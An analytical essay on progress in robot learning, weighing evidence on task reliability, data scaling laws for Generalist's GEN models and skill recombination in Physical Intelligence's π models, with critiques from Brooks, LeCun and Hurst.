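At home, speed matters even less. A robot that takes an hour to fold the laundry while its owner is out still saves the owner the work. Cooking is an exception, because pasta can overcook if the robot is slow to drain it.

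Running a robot for longer or adding a second one can make up for slow work, but neither helps if the robot can't handle an unfamiliar duvet. A person then has to finish the job or collect more training data, and a household won't want to retrain its robot when it buys new pans.

Recent progress in folding has been more in endurance than in speed. In 2022 a research system called SpeedFolding folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with 93 percent success, compared with three to six an hour for earlier systems (Michigan Public, 2022). An improved version of DYNA-1 folds about 40 shirts an hour. Quicker movements cause vibration and larger errors with clothing, which can lower the success rate (fnnews, 2026).

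### How far to trust the grades

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell robots and choose what to film. Rivière and Denain acknowledge this and often point out missing tests or sped-up footage. Where they lack figures, they infer them. They put the reliability of underwater robots well above 99 percent because customers have kept using them for years. Their warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists. They give prices for many robots, but seldom the cost of completing a task.

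The grades also depend on judgement, and the standard varies. Epoch AI put watering plants above the lowest grade because robots had attempted every core step. It did the same for taking out the trash, although no robot had closed the bag or removed it from an indoor bin, on the grounds that the task is simpler than cooking or assembling furniture. It marked down cleaning a kitchen because no single robot had done the whole job, but counted transporting people as a pilot despite the same gap. Cooking might have scored higher if the definition had not required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Navigation and warehouse picking would still lead if these tasks moved up or down a grade.

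Tests by outsiders can give much worse results. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail about 88 percent of household tasks. This figure and the survey's milder grades can both be true, because Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot at each task.

Good independent tests are scarce partly because they are expensive. Researchers need either large simulations or real robots, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt, according to itcanthink's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* Expert opinion is a risky substitute. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist who devised a set of "Olympic" challenges for household robots said he had "wildly underestimated" robots that have cameras but no sense of touch.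 He had thought that using a key would require force sensing, but more video demonstrations were enough.

### What has changed since February

Most of the grades still look right in December 2026. Warehouse handling remains in production and has grown. Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Delivery is still at the pilot stage, but it has spread from food to laundry in a Los Angeles trial reported in Robotics 24/7's *Serve Robotics expands, partners with NoScrubs for autonomous laundry delivery* (2026).

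Package sorting has much stronger evidence but probably the same grade. In May, three humanoids made by the company Figure handled 33,137 packages in a livestream of more than 26 hours, according to The Robot Beat (2026), an AI-generated news briefing. Figure's chief executive claimed "zero failures", but viewers spotted handling errors and resets. The run is good evidence of endurance, but it was a company livestream rather than a deployment.

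The grades for cooking and precise insertion stay the same. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reported in October that Dyna says its new robot, Taku, can chop vegetables, but that is still a long way from learning recipes. For insertion, Dyna reports that DYNA-2 raised success on high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent, but doesn't say whether the objects were new to the robot.

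On furniture assembly, the survey left out *Fabrica*, a relevant system from MIT. Its software plans the steps from the parts' shapes, and two robot arms then assemble objects with several parts. This is more than a fragment of the task, though the system also designs special fixtures to hold each object. There is no clear sign of a new grade for PC cables, plants, kitchens, trash, transporting people or underwater inspection.

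Laundry has moved up to the pilot stage, and may already have been there when the survey came out. In December 2025, a robot called Isaac was folding customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundry service, at about two minutes an item, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Clothes-folding robot joins San Francisco laundry service, boosting business and curiosity* (2025). Eight days after the survey came out, Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026) described a home version that folds laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. Another company, Sunday, reports 99 percent success in homes new to its robot, even with clothes that are inside out or in piles, according to humanoid.guide. If outside tests confirm that figure, that would remove the main objection to household laundry robots.

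Tidying may have reached the pilot stage too. Hart (2026) reports in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* that Gatsby, a San Francisco company, has sent humanoids to clean apartments for $150 a visit since May. However, Figure's robots failed 44 percent of their tasks in unfamiliar homes in September. Whether tidying earns that grade depends on how much of the cleaning Gatsby's robots do on their own. DeGeurin notes that Neo, another home robot, does chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely, and such work wouldn't count in the survey.

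## Generalist AI: does more data predictably make robots better?

Robots may cope badly with new objects and places simply because they have trained on too little data. Text and pictures were plentiful, but there were hardly any records of how people's hands move while they wash up or pack a box. With enough of these records, robots might improve as language models did.

### The 100,000-year data gap

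Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025). By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images, while the largest set of robot data reported at the time came to about one year. If collection continued at that rate, he wrote, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

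Physical Intelligence spent a year collecting about 10,000 hours of data for its first robot foundation model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* A year of continuous recording is 8,760 hours. Teleoperation is painstaking, and trainers often repeat the same task many times.

Goldberg doubted that simulation or online video could fill the gap soon. Simulators still model contact inaccurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Goldberg advised getting robots into paid work by combining learned policies with conventional engineering, then training on the data they record. He has a stake in this approach as a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, whose parcel-sorting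 machines gathered 22 years of data in four years.

The 100,000-year figure is better read as a ratio than as a forecast. As a forecast, it assumes that data collection won't speed up and that robots need as much data as language models did, but a better training method might need far less.

Companies also collect data faster now, mainly because they found a way to do it without robots. Generalist AI, which trains models for robots of many shapes, gives people cheap devices to wear or hold, including pairs of handheld grippers. The devices record what is in view and how the hands move as people do ordinary jobs in homes, warehouses and factories. YouTube videos lack this movement data. People also work faster this way than by teleoperation, where the signal lags, the view is poor and the operator can't feel the object. Other companies, including Figure, also record human behaviour.

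By November 2025 Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. In April 2026 it reported over 500,000 hours. Dyna Robotics has since trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours (about 114 years) of human and robot video, according to *RoboJEPA* (2026). The largest collection grew roughly a hundredfold in the year after Goldberg's editorial, although part of the growth comes from counting recordings of people.

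Generalist would still need about 1,700 years to collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data at 10,000 hours a week. The company doesn't regard this as a serious obstacle. In a post on its research approach, Generalist (2026) called the scarcity of robot data "not a long-term view". Whether it is right depends on how much robots improve with each additional hour of data.

### GEN-0 and its scaling law

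Generalist tried to measure that gain with GEN-0, a robot foundation model it announced in November 2025. The company pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of data, then post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. Its main measure was prediction error. The model predicts the next movement in a recording it has not trained on, and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded movements.

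Whether more training kept helping depended on model size. Models with 1 billion parameters improved at first and then stalled, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist calls this stalling "ossification" in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Researchers had seen it in language models of only about 10 million parameters, so Generalist suggested that a model must be much larger to begin learning physical skills, as Moravec's paradox would predict. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of model learn from very different data. It is more certain that a team training a small model could wrongly conclude that more data doesn't help.

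For the larger models, prediction error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in recorded movement sequences, and L(D) is the prediction error on a given task after post-training. Researchers fit the constants D_c and α to the results. D_c sets the overall level of the error, and α sets how quickly the error falls as D grows.

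If the data grows by a factor of k, the new error is (D_c / kD)^α, which is the old error multiplied by k^(−α). The error halves when k^(−α) = 1/2, which gives k = 2^(1/α). For illustration, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data if α is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much if α is 0.1. So even when error falls predictably with more data, collecting enough data to reduce it very far can be too expensive.

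Generalist uses its law for planning. For example, it predicted how well a model trained on a billion movement sequences would handle clothes in a real workplace, including buttoning and hanging them. Such predictions are less reliable far beyond the measured range. In the formula, the error approaches zero as data grows, but some error will remain in practice because people reach for the same cup in slightly different ways, and no amount of data will let a model predict exactly which way a given person will choose.

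The company also compared GEN-0 models on real robots in blind tests. With 5.6 hours of task-specific data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. But the highest success rates, up to 99 percent, still depended on using all of the task-specific data, more than 550 hours, as well as pretraining.

### GEN-1 and the 99 percent figure

GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026, needed much less robot data. The company pretrained it on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices, with no data from robots. About one hour of robot data per task was then enough for the model to learn both the task and the robot's body. The average success rate was 19 percent for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining, 64 percent for pretrained GEN-0, and 99 percent for GEN-1.

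Those averages match the results for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist also showed long runs without human help, including runs on two tasks for which it gave no comparison with earlier models.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Successes in a row | Success rate the run supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 | 98.5% |
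| Fold boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 | 98.5% |
| Pack phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | Over 100 | 97% |
| Fold T-shirts | Not given | Not given | Not given | 86 | 96.5% |
| Pack blocks | Not given | Not given | Not given | Over 1,800 | 99.8% |

The last column uses the statistical rule of three. If a robot fails at each attempt with probability p, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops below 5 percent once p is larger than about 3/n, so a run of n successes is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than 3/n. For 86 shirts, 3/n is about 3.5 percent, which supports a success rate of at least 96.5 percent. It takes about 300 successes in a row to support 99 percent, and only the block-packing run is that long. Generalist may have based its 99 percent figures on other trials too.

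The rule also holds only if nobody picked the run because it went well. A robot with a true success rate of 97 percent would fold 86 shirts in a row about 7 percent of the time. If the company filmed ten such runs, it would have a better than even chance of getting at least one without a failure. And a run covers only that day's conditions, with one type of shirt on one table.

Even a true 99 percent success rate leaves some work for people. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as GEN-0. If it folded without a pause, it would handle about 300 boxes an hour and fail on three of them. That may be good enough for some businesses. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

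The rise from 19 to 64 percent is strong evidence for pretraining on human recordings, because Generalist compared the same model with and without it. The rise from 64 to 99 percent is much weaker evidence for the scaling law. The amount of data nearly doubled between the two models. Even with α at 0.3, that would lower the prediction error by about 17 percent, whereas the failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. Generalist also credits more computing power, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. GEN-1 is an impressive advance, but more data probably explains only part of it.

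The company also chose the tasks. In all of them, the robot works at a fixed spot with a steady supply of similar objects, so they test reliability far more than transfer. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent and that others would need an even higher rate or more speed to be useful. It also has a large financial interest in the idea that data makes robots better. In June, Dotson (2026) reported in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* that the company had raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation.

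### What other researchers have measured

The broadest outside check, Sartor and Thompson's *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), predates GEN-0. Sartor and Thompson reviewed 327 papers and found that 13 percent tested how performance changed with more data, larger models or more computing power. They then fitted power laws to the failure rates, which are a more useful measure than prediction error for anyone who needs a robot to complete a task.

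Their median α for data was 0.217, so halving the failure rate took about 24 times as much data. The mean α was 0.389 for tasks like those in the training data, where halving failures took six times as much data, and 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, where it took nearly 90 times as much. More data therefore seems to help least with transfer to unfamiliar tasks, the main ability a general-purpose robot needs.

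The best success rate in each study averaged 67 percent. Raising that to 99 percent means cutting failures by a factor of 33, which at the median α would take about ten million times as much data. Nobody will collect that much, so robots can reach such reliability only if much of the improvement comes from better methods, as it apparently did for GEN-1.

These estimates are rough because many of the studies had only two or three data points, and half of them varied the data by a factor of ten or less. A low α also doesn't prove that scaling will fail. Sartor and Thompson cite a value of 0.076 for language, at which halving the prediction error would take about 9,000 times the data. Language models became useful anyway, helped by ready-made text and sudden jumps in skill. Robot developers have to pay for their data, so they depend more on such jumps. Sartor and Thompson found them in 18 of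 275 data comparisons, where a robot that had never succeeded with the least data began to succeed with more.

Newer studies test the wearable-camera idea directly. The most encouraging is *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company Nvidia and two American universities. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, using software to estimate how the hands moved. They then gave each model a few robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 with the least video to 0.71 with the most. These scores include partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71 percent of its tasks.

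Prediction error in the same experiment followed an almost perfectly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

This works if D is in thousands of hours. If D were in single hours, the unit given in the paper, the error would be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared difference. Between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, the error fell by about 37 percent. If the line continued, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, only about three times as much data as Dyna has already used, so the trend has to flatten before then.

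In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. The team, mainly at Tsinghua University, kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about 20 percent. Errors for the fingers and the wrist's rotation did not improve consistently. The researchers suspect that video gives too rough an estimate of small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments once they touch an object.

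Success in a simulated kitchen rose only from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one type of model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for another. With 240 attempts per model, each gain is only 13 or 14 more successes, which could be due to chance, though that is less likely because both models improved. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because most of the range that Yuan and colleagues tested lies below the 1,000 hours at which Zheng and colleagues began. The models Yuan and colleagues used also already had robot data to learn from, which left less for the human recordings to add.

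The variety of training data may matter more than the number of hours. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of human recordings with a similar amount from a single source, wrist errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large, although other differences between the two training sets may explain some of the increase. Generalist also reports that the quality and diversity of its data matter more than the volume. An hour recorded in a new kitchen is probably more useful than another hour in the same one, so total hours are a poor guide to which company has the best data.

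The finger results suggest that robots will not become more precise simply by learning to handle more objects and places. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision and variety as largely separate problems. If that is right, more recordings could quickly improve household tidying while plugging in cables inside a computer remained difficult.

### Why prediction error is a poor guide to success

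Much of the evidence for scaling concerns prediction error, not whether the robot completes its task. Average error counts a five-millimetre error the same whether the arm is crossing a table, where it is harmless, or lining up a phone with its case, where it ruins the attempt.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested the connection between prediction error and success with four learned policies on a low-cost arm. As the number of demonstrations grew from 12 to 200, prediction error fell and success rose. One policy succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. A pretrained model from Physical Intelligence succeeded in 16 of 40 with only 12 demonstrations, which is further evidence that pretraining helps robots learn from fewer demonstrations.

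But among versions trained on the same demonstrations, those with lower prediction error did not succeed more often. Error and success had moved together only because both improved with more data. Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error closely tracked real performance, but their models were also trained on different amounts of data, so the same explanation could apply. A developer can't safely use a smooth error curve to predict when a robot will be reliable enough to sell.

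Tests on real robots avoid this problem, and they generally show better results with more data. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) trained five versions of a model on between zero and 7,831 hours of human recordings, with everything else held fixed. Success on real robots rose with each increase in data and had not levelled off at the largest amount. The test was small, with four tasks and 20 attempts at each, but a steady rise over five versions is unlikely to be luck. It is by now fairly well established that more data helps, but not by how much, and *RoboJEPA* still called scaling laws in robotics "largely an open question" in October 2026.

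### GEN-1.5 and learning from one demonstration

Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, showed a different benefit of scale. It can attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. A person performs the task with handheld grippers, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task without further training, much as GPT-3 could continue a pattern from an example in its prompt.

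Across ten tasks, including opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59 percent of the time. After ten small updates to the model, based on five minutes of demonstrations for each task, the average rose to 83 percent. Generalist says in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that it never specifically trained the model to learn this way. Ted Xiao, who used to work on robotics at Google DeepMind, called learning from one demonstration the field's "holy grail" and said the result reminded him of his first experience with GPT-3, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

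This is a step towards skill at new tasks, one of the advantages that helped text and image generators spread. But it is unclear how new the tasks were. Generalist did not deliberately add them to the training data, but recordings from so many homes and workplaces probably include people opening jars and zips. The company compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

Some behaviour is harder to explain as memory. Engineers gave the model five minutes of demonstrations in which a person swept a block into a bowl with a brush. When they handed the robot a banana instead, it swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, a behaviour for which Generalist found no close match in its training data. The company selected these examples and gives no success rate for them.

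GEN-1.5 had been training for more than eight months, and its prediction error was still falling. Generalist had changed the model's design during that time, so the improvement can't be attributed to more data alone. The tasks were also very short. If a job had five such steps and each succeeded 83 percent of the time, the robot would complete the job on only about 39 percent of attempts. In one demonstration, Generalist gave the model separate examples of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, and the robot did both in sequence, working out the movements in between itself.

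## Physical Intelligence: can a robot combine skills to do something new?

GEN-1.5 joined two actions that people had demonstrated separately. A general-purpose robot would have to combine its skills to do jobs that nobody has demonstrated. This is the goal of Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that five roboticists left Google to co-found. In October 2024 the company announced its first model, π0 (pi-zero), which it described as a first step towards robots that people could simply ask to do a task.

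### Why recombination matters

Language models routinely combine skills. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) gives the example of a model that can translate English into French and write JSON, a standard data format. The model can produce a French translation in JSON without being taught that combination.

Recombining skills could greatly reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Suppose a household robot needs 50 actions, such as opening, pouring and wiping, and has to deal with 200 kinds of object. If a quarter of the pairs make sense, there are 2,500 tasks. Someone would have to demonstrate every task to a robot that can't recombine skills, while a robot that can might need only enough examples to learn the 50 actions and the 200 objects. Each further action would then add about 50 tasks. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes the same point in BusinessGhana's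 *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, saying that once a model starts remixing what it has learned, its capabilities go up "more than linearly with the amount of data".

Robot models lacked this ability partly because of how developers collected their data. Web text mentions the same thing in many contexts, whereas robot developers recorded one task at a time, usually done the same way. If every recording of a dirty table shows plates going into the dish bin and rubbish into the trash, a model can predict the movements from the picture alone. Training then gives it little pressure to use the instruction, so it may never learn that "plate" and "bin" are separate ideas that can be combined in other ways. Developers usually got their best results by fine-tuning a copy of the model for each task, which made the copy better at that task but no more general.

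### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model is a model of images and text that has been further trained to produce robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Over 17 months, Google's staff teleoperated 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks. Training on recordings of these tasks taught the model to turn an instruction and a camera image into a string of numbers specifying where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open.

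In one test, RT-2 correctly moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. It had learned who she was from the web and how to move a can from the robot data. Applying a familiar movement to a new idea is easier than combining several movements to do a new task.

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, has more parts. Suppose someone asks it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to the technical paper, *π0.7* (2026), the system works as follows:

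1. A language model turns the request into an instruction for the next step, such as "open the air fryer". A person can supply these instructions instead.
2. An image generator with 14 billion parameters draws what the cameras should see when that step is complete. These pictures, or subgoal images, take 1.25 seconds to produce, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.
3. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters takes in the instruction, the subgoal images, the robot's joint positions, and the current and recent views from up to four cameras.
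4. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, produces the next 50 movement commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds, much as a diffusion model turns noise into a picture.
5. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these commands, and the system then plans the next 50 from fresh images. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so this happens at least every half second.

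Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI worried in 2021 that models that can understand video would be too large to steer a robot in real time. π0.7 avoids this problem by keeping the large image generator out of the fast cycle. The other two networks run in at most 127 milliseconds on a single high-end chip.

During training, the prompt also includes how long each recorded attempt took, how good it was on a scale up to 5, and whether it contained a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a time faster than about 85 percent of the recorded attempts. The model can therefore learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them.

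To test the labels, the company sorted its recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. It then trained models on the best 30, 50 or 80 percent of the recordings, or on all of them. Models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while those trained without labels could get worse. This is useful because the field is short of data and robots produce plenty of failed attempts.

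### π0.5 and unfamiliar homes

Before it tried new tasks, Physical Intelligence tested mobile robots in new places. In April 2025 it had them attempt to put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors in homes that were not in the training data. *π0.5* (2025) describes the model, which learned from a deliberate mixture of sources. Only about 400 hours of its data came from the kind of mobile robot in the test. The rest included recordings from stationary arms in many other homes and from other types of robot, along with captioned pictures and questions about images from the web.

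The researchers then trained versions that each left out one source. They tested these versions on cleaning tasks and on a simpler job, moving unfamiliar objects named in the prompt into a drawer.

| Training data | Cleaning: success | Unfamiliar objects: followed the instruction | Unfamiliar objects: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 80% | 74% |
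| Without other types of robot | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference to ordinary cleaning, but it helped the robot recognize objects it had never handled. Data from other homes mattered for everything, even though it came from robots that couldn't move around. Some of the drop in performance may reflect having less robot data, since each version was trained without one source, and nothing replaced it.

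Another test varied the number of homes and other places in the training data. With only about 100 places, π0.5 did almost as well in a new home as a model that had trained in that home. This suggests that a company could sell kitchen robots without collecting recordings from every kitchen.

The success rates here are averages over parts of a task, such as the share of objects put in the right place, so a robot scoring 83 percent may still leave something on the floor in most rooms. Physical Intelligence also acknowledged that the model often made mistakes and was meant to use existing skills in new settings, not to learn new ones.

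### π∗0.6 and learning from practice

Physical Intelligence observed that training a robot only on human demonstrations easily gets it to succeed half the time, but rarely gets it to succeed every time at a person's speed. The people giving demonstrations don't often make the mistakes a robot makes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them.

In November 2025 the company introduced Recap, a reinforcement learning method described in *π∗0.6* (2025). The robot first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the real task, sometimes on its own and sometimes with a person stepping in to correct some of its errors. A second model, the value function, learns from all these attempts to estimate how well the robot is doing at any moment.

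The value function allows the system to judge single movements. In simplified form, the advantage of a movement is

A = V(after) − V(before)

where V is the estimated value of the situation. For illustration, let V be the chance of finishing the job. If a half-folded shirt has a 70 percent chance of ending up properly folded, and a careless tug lowers that to 50 percent, the tug has an advantage of −0.2. Training attaches this information to the recorded movements, and the robot then asks for movements with a high advantage. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

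This is improvement through use, which also helped text and image generators. It is harder for a robot, because every attempt takes real time and a person has to supervise some of them. It also made the robot better at a chosen task without teaching it new ones. The improved models still needed human help. In February 2026 a customer using Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders told the company that each version had been faster and more reliable than the last, which meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

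π0.7 brought these specialists together. The company trained it on their recorded attempts, and the single model then matched their success at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes without fine-tuning. It was faster than they were at building boxes and folding mixed laundry. So one model can hold many skills at a high standard, although specialists had to learn several of those skills first.

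### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of a robot loading an air fryer. In the test, π0.7 earned a point each for opening the fryer, picking up a sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. It didn't have to switch the fryer on.

When the robot received only the overall request, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person then coached it through the job one spoken instruction at a time. Subgoal images improved its performance further. The company's earlier models did very poorly even with coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions reliably.

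The researchers next used the coach's instructions to train the language model that chooses each step. The robot could then do the job on its own about as well as with a coach. The same approach worked on four other tasks, including toasting a bagel, and nobody had to teleoperate the robot. If this works for many kinds of tasks, a cook or a cleaner could teach a robot by explaining the job, which would take far less work than recording hundreds of demonstrations.

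The wording of the instructions greatly affected the robot's success rate. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told TechCrunch, in the report BusinessGhana republished, that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5 percent of the time. After she and her colleagues spent about half an hour improving the instructions, it succeeded 95 percent of the time. The robot evidently already had the necessary skills. But the researchers could keep rewording the instructions until something worked, and a new owner might get a success rate closer to 5 percent.

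The novelty of the task is also debatable. The company searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from DROID, a public collection of robot data. It considered them quite different from the test. The Decoder disagreed after looking at the DROID video, which shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, nearly the same task with a different object. π0.7 still had to do it with another robot in another kitchen, so the result is good evidence of transfer but weak evidence that the model invented a new combination of skills.

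A less publicized experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained one model without the 20 percent of their data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. The first did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks, although both had the same amount of data. Variety itself therefore helped, as it would if the model were recombining skills. The experiment isn't conclusive, because the most varied recordings may also be the most likely to include something close to the test tasks.

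π0.7 could also go against the habits in its data. Asked to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, it did so far more reliably than earlier models. It managed several short tasks with no demonstrations, including pressing down a French press and wiping headphones. Overall, the *π0.7* paper puts success at 60 to 80 percent for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often above 90 percent for familiar ones. That gap is small enough to suggest real generality, but a robot that fails at a new job one time in four is not yet much help in a kitchen.

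### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

Skills can also transfer between robot bodies. Physical Intelligence had recorded its shirt-folding demonstrations mostly on a pair of light arms. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, an industrial model that is longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. The training data contained no examples of this kind of robot folding laundry.

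π0.7 changed its technique to suit the new arms. On the light arms, operators usually tilted the gripper to trap the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model reached straight down. With subgoal images, it folded the shirt successfully 80 percent of the time.

For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who had an average of 375 hours' practice across its robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. They had three attempts each and no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6 percent of the time and did slightly better than the model on partial credit, with 90.9 percent against 85.6. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6 percent, so the count may have been slightly different.)

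With so few attempts, a measured rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 63 to 90 percent, so the test can't show that the model and the operators were equally good. The test also didn't compare the robot with a person folding a shirt by hand, which is much easier than using two heavy machines. The operators would probably have improved with an hour's practice. Even so, 80 percent is impressive for a robot with no folding data of its own. This result means a company can record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use them on strong industrial ones, and may not have to start again each time it changes its hardware.

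### What fine-tuning adds

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted the "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges for household robots devised by someone outside the company. It said that fine-tuning its latest model had allowed it to "solve" a series of very difficult tasks, but the average success rate was about 52 percent, so "solve" overstates the result. The company also ran the tests itself. Because it trained the model for each event, the results are a better measure of how quickly the model can learn than of whether it can improvise. A later model, π0.7, came close to the fine-tuned models' scores on three of the events without fine-tuning: making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out and driving through a self-closing door.

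The Toyota Research Institute made a more careful comparison in *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2025). It tested policies pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned for one against policies trained only on that task. The trials were run in random order, and the people running the robots didn't know which policy was in control. The pretrained policies generally did better, handled changes to the scene better and needed only a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task. Without fine-tuning, their advantage was much less consistent.

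Toyota's result is less spectacular than the air fryer demo but more trustworthy. If a robot used to need 500 demonstrations to learn a task, it might now need 100 to 170. This would make many small automation projects affordable, but someone would still have to carry out each one.

### Touch, imitation and the limits of data

Several well-known researchers think this line of work will fall short. Rodney Brooks, a co-creator of the Roomba robot vacuum, argued in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records none of what they sense. He pointed to experiments in which people with numb fingertips struggled to light a match even though they could see it. He thinks speech and image systems succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures,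 but that they have no comparable way to record touch.

π0.7 is a partial answer. It relies on cameras and joint positions, has simple two-fingered grippers, and can nevertheless fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso. Useful handwork evidently requires less touch than Brooks's argument might lead one to expect. But cloth shows visibly where it is being pulled, and a slightly crooked fold does no harm. A plug that has clicked into place can look exactly like one that is a millimetre short. Nothing in these tests shows that cameras are enough for that kind of work, or for hands with as many joints as a person's. A good experiment would give the same policy touch sensors and see how much better it became at connecting cables.

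Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the way these models learn. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, he said at Davos in January that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that methods that worked for language don't work for robotics. LeCun has long maintained that a machine should learn to predict what its actions will do and then plan with those predictions. A policy that copies demonstrations learns what a person did in a given situation, but not what would have happened otherwise. It can't work out what to do when something unfamiliar goes wrong, and nobody can demonstrate every possible mishap.

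The evidence against the strongest form of this view is fairly good. π∗0.6 learned from the results of its own actions as well as from demonstrations, and π0.7 often succeeds at tasks for which nobody collected demonstrations. π0.7 also has a limited ability to predict, since its image generator produces a picture of how the scene should look after each step. But it produces only the desired outcome, whereas LeCun wants a model that compares several possible actions and chooses the one with the best result. π0.7 still depends on people for planning. "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast'," Levine told TechCrunch, although it usually works if someone explains each step.

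Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, calls the idea that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed. He also says it is easy to build a robot that looks like a person but far harder to build one that moves like one. Together, these remarks suggest that if a robot's motors and joints can't yield and push back as muscles do, better control software can't fully make up for it, however many recordings it learns from.

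Physical Intelligence's experiments support part of what Hurst says, because the variety and labelling of the data mattered as well as the amount. The shirt-folding result counts somewhat against him, since better software enabled heavy arms to do delicate work they were poorly suited to. But all the robots in these tests had wheels or stood still, so the results can't show whether more data would make a robot walk, balance and carry things as a person does.

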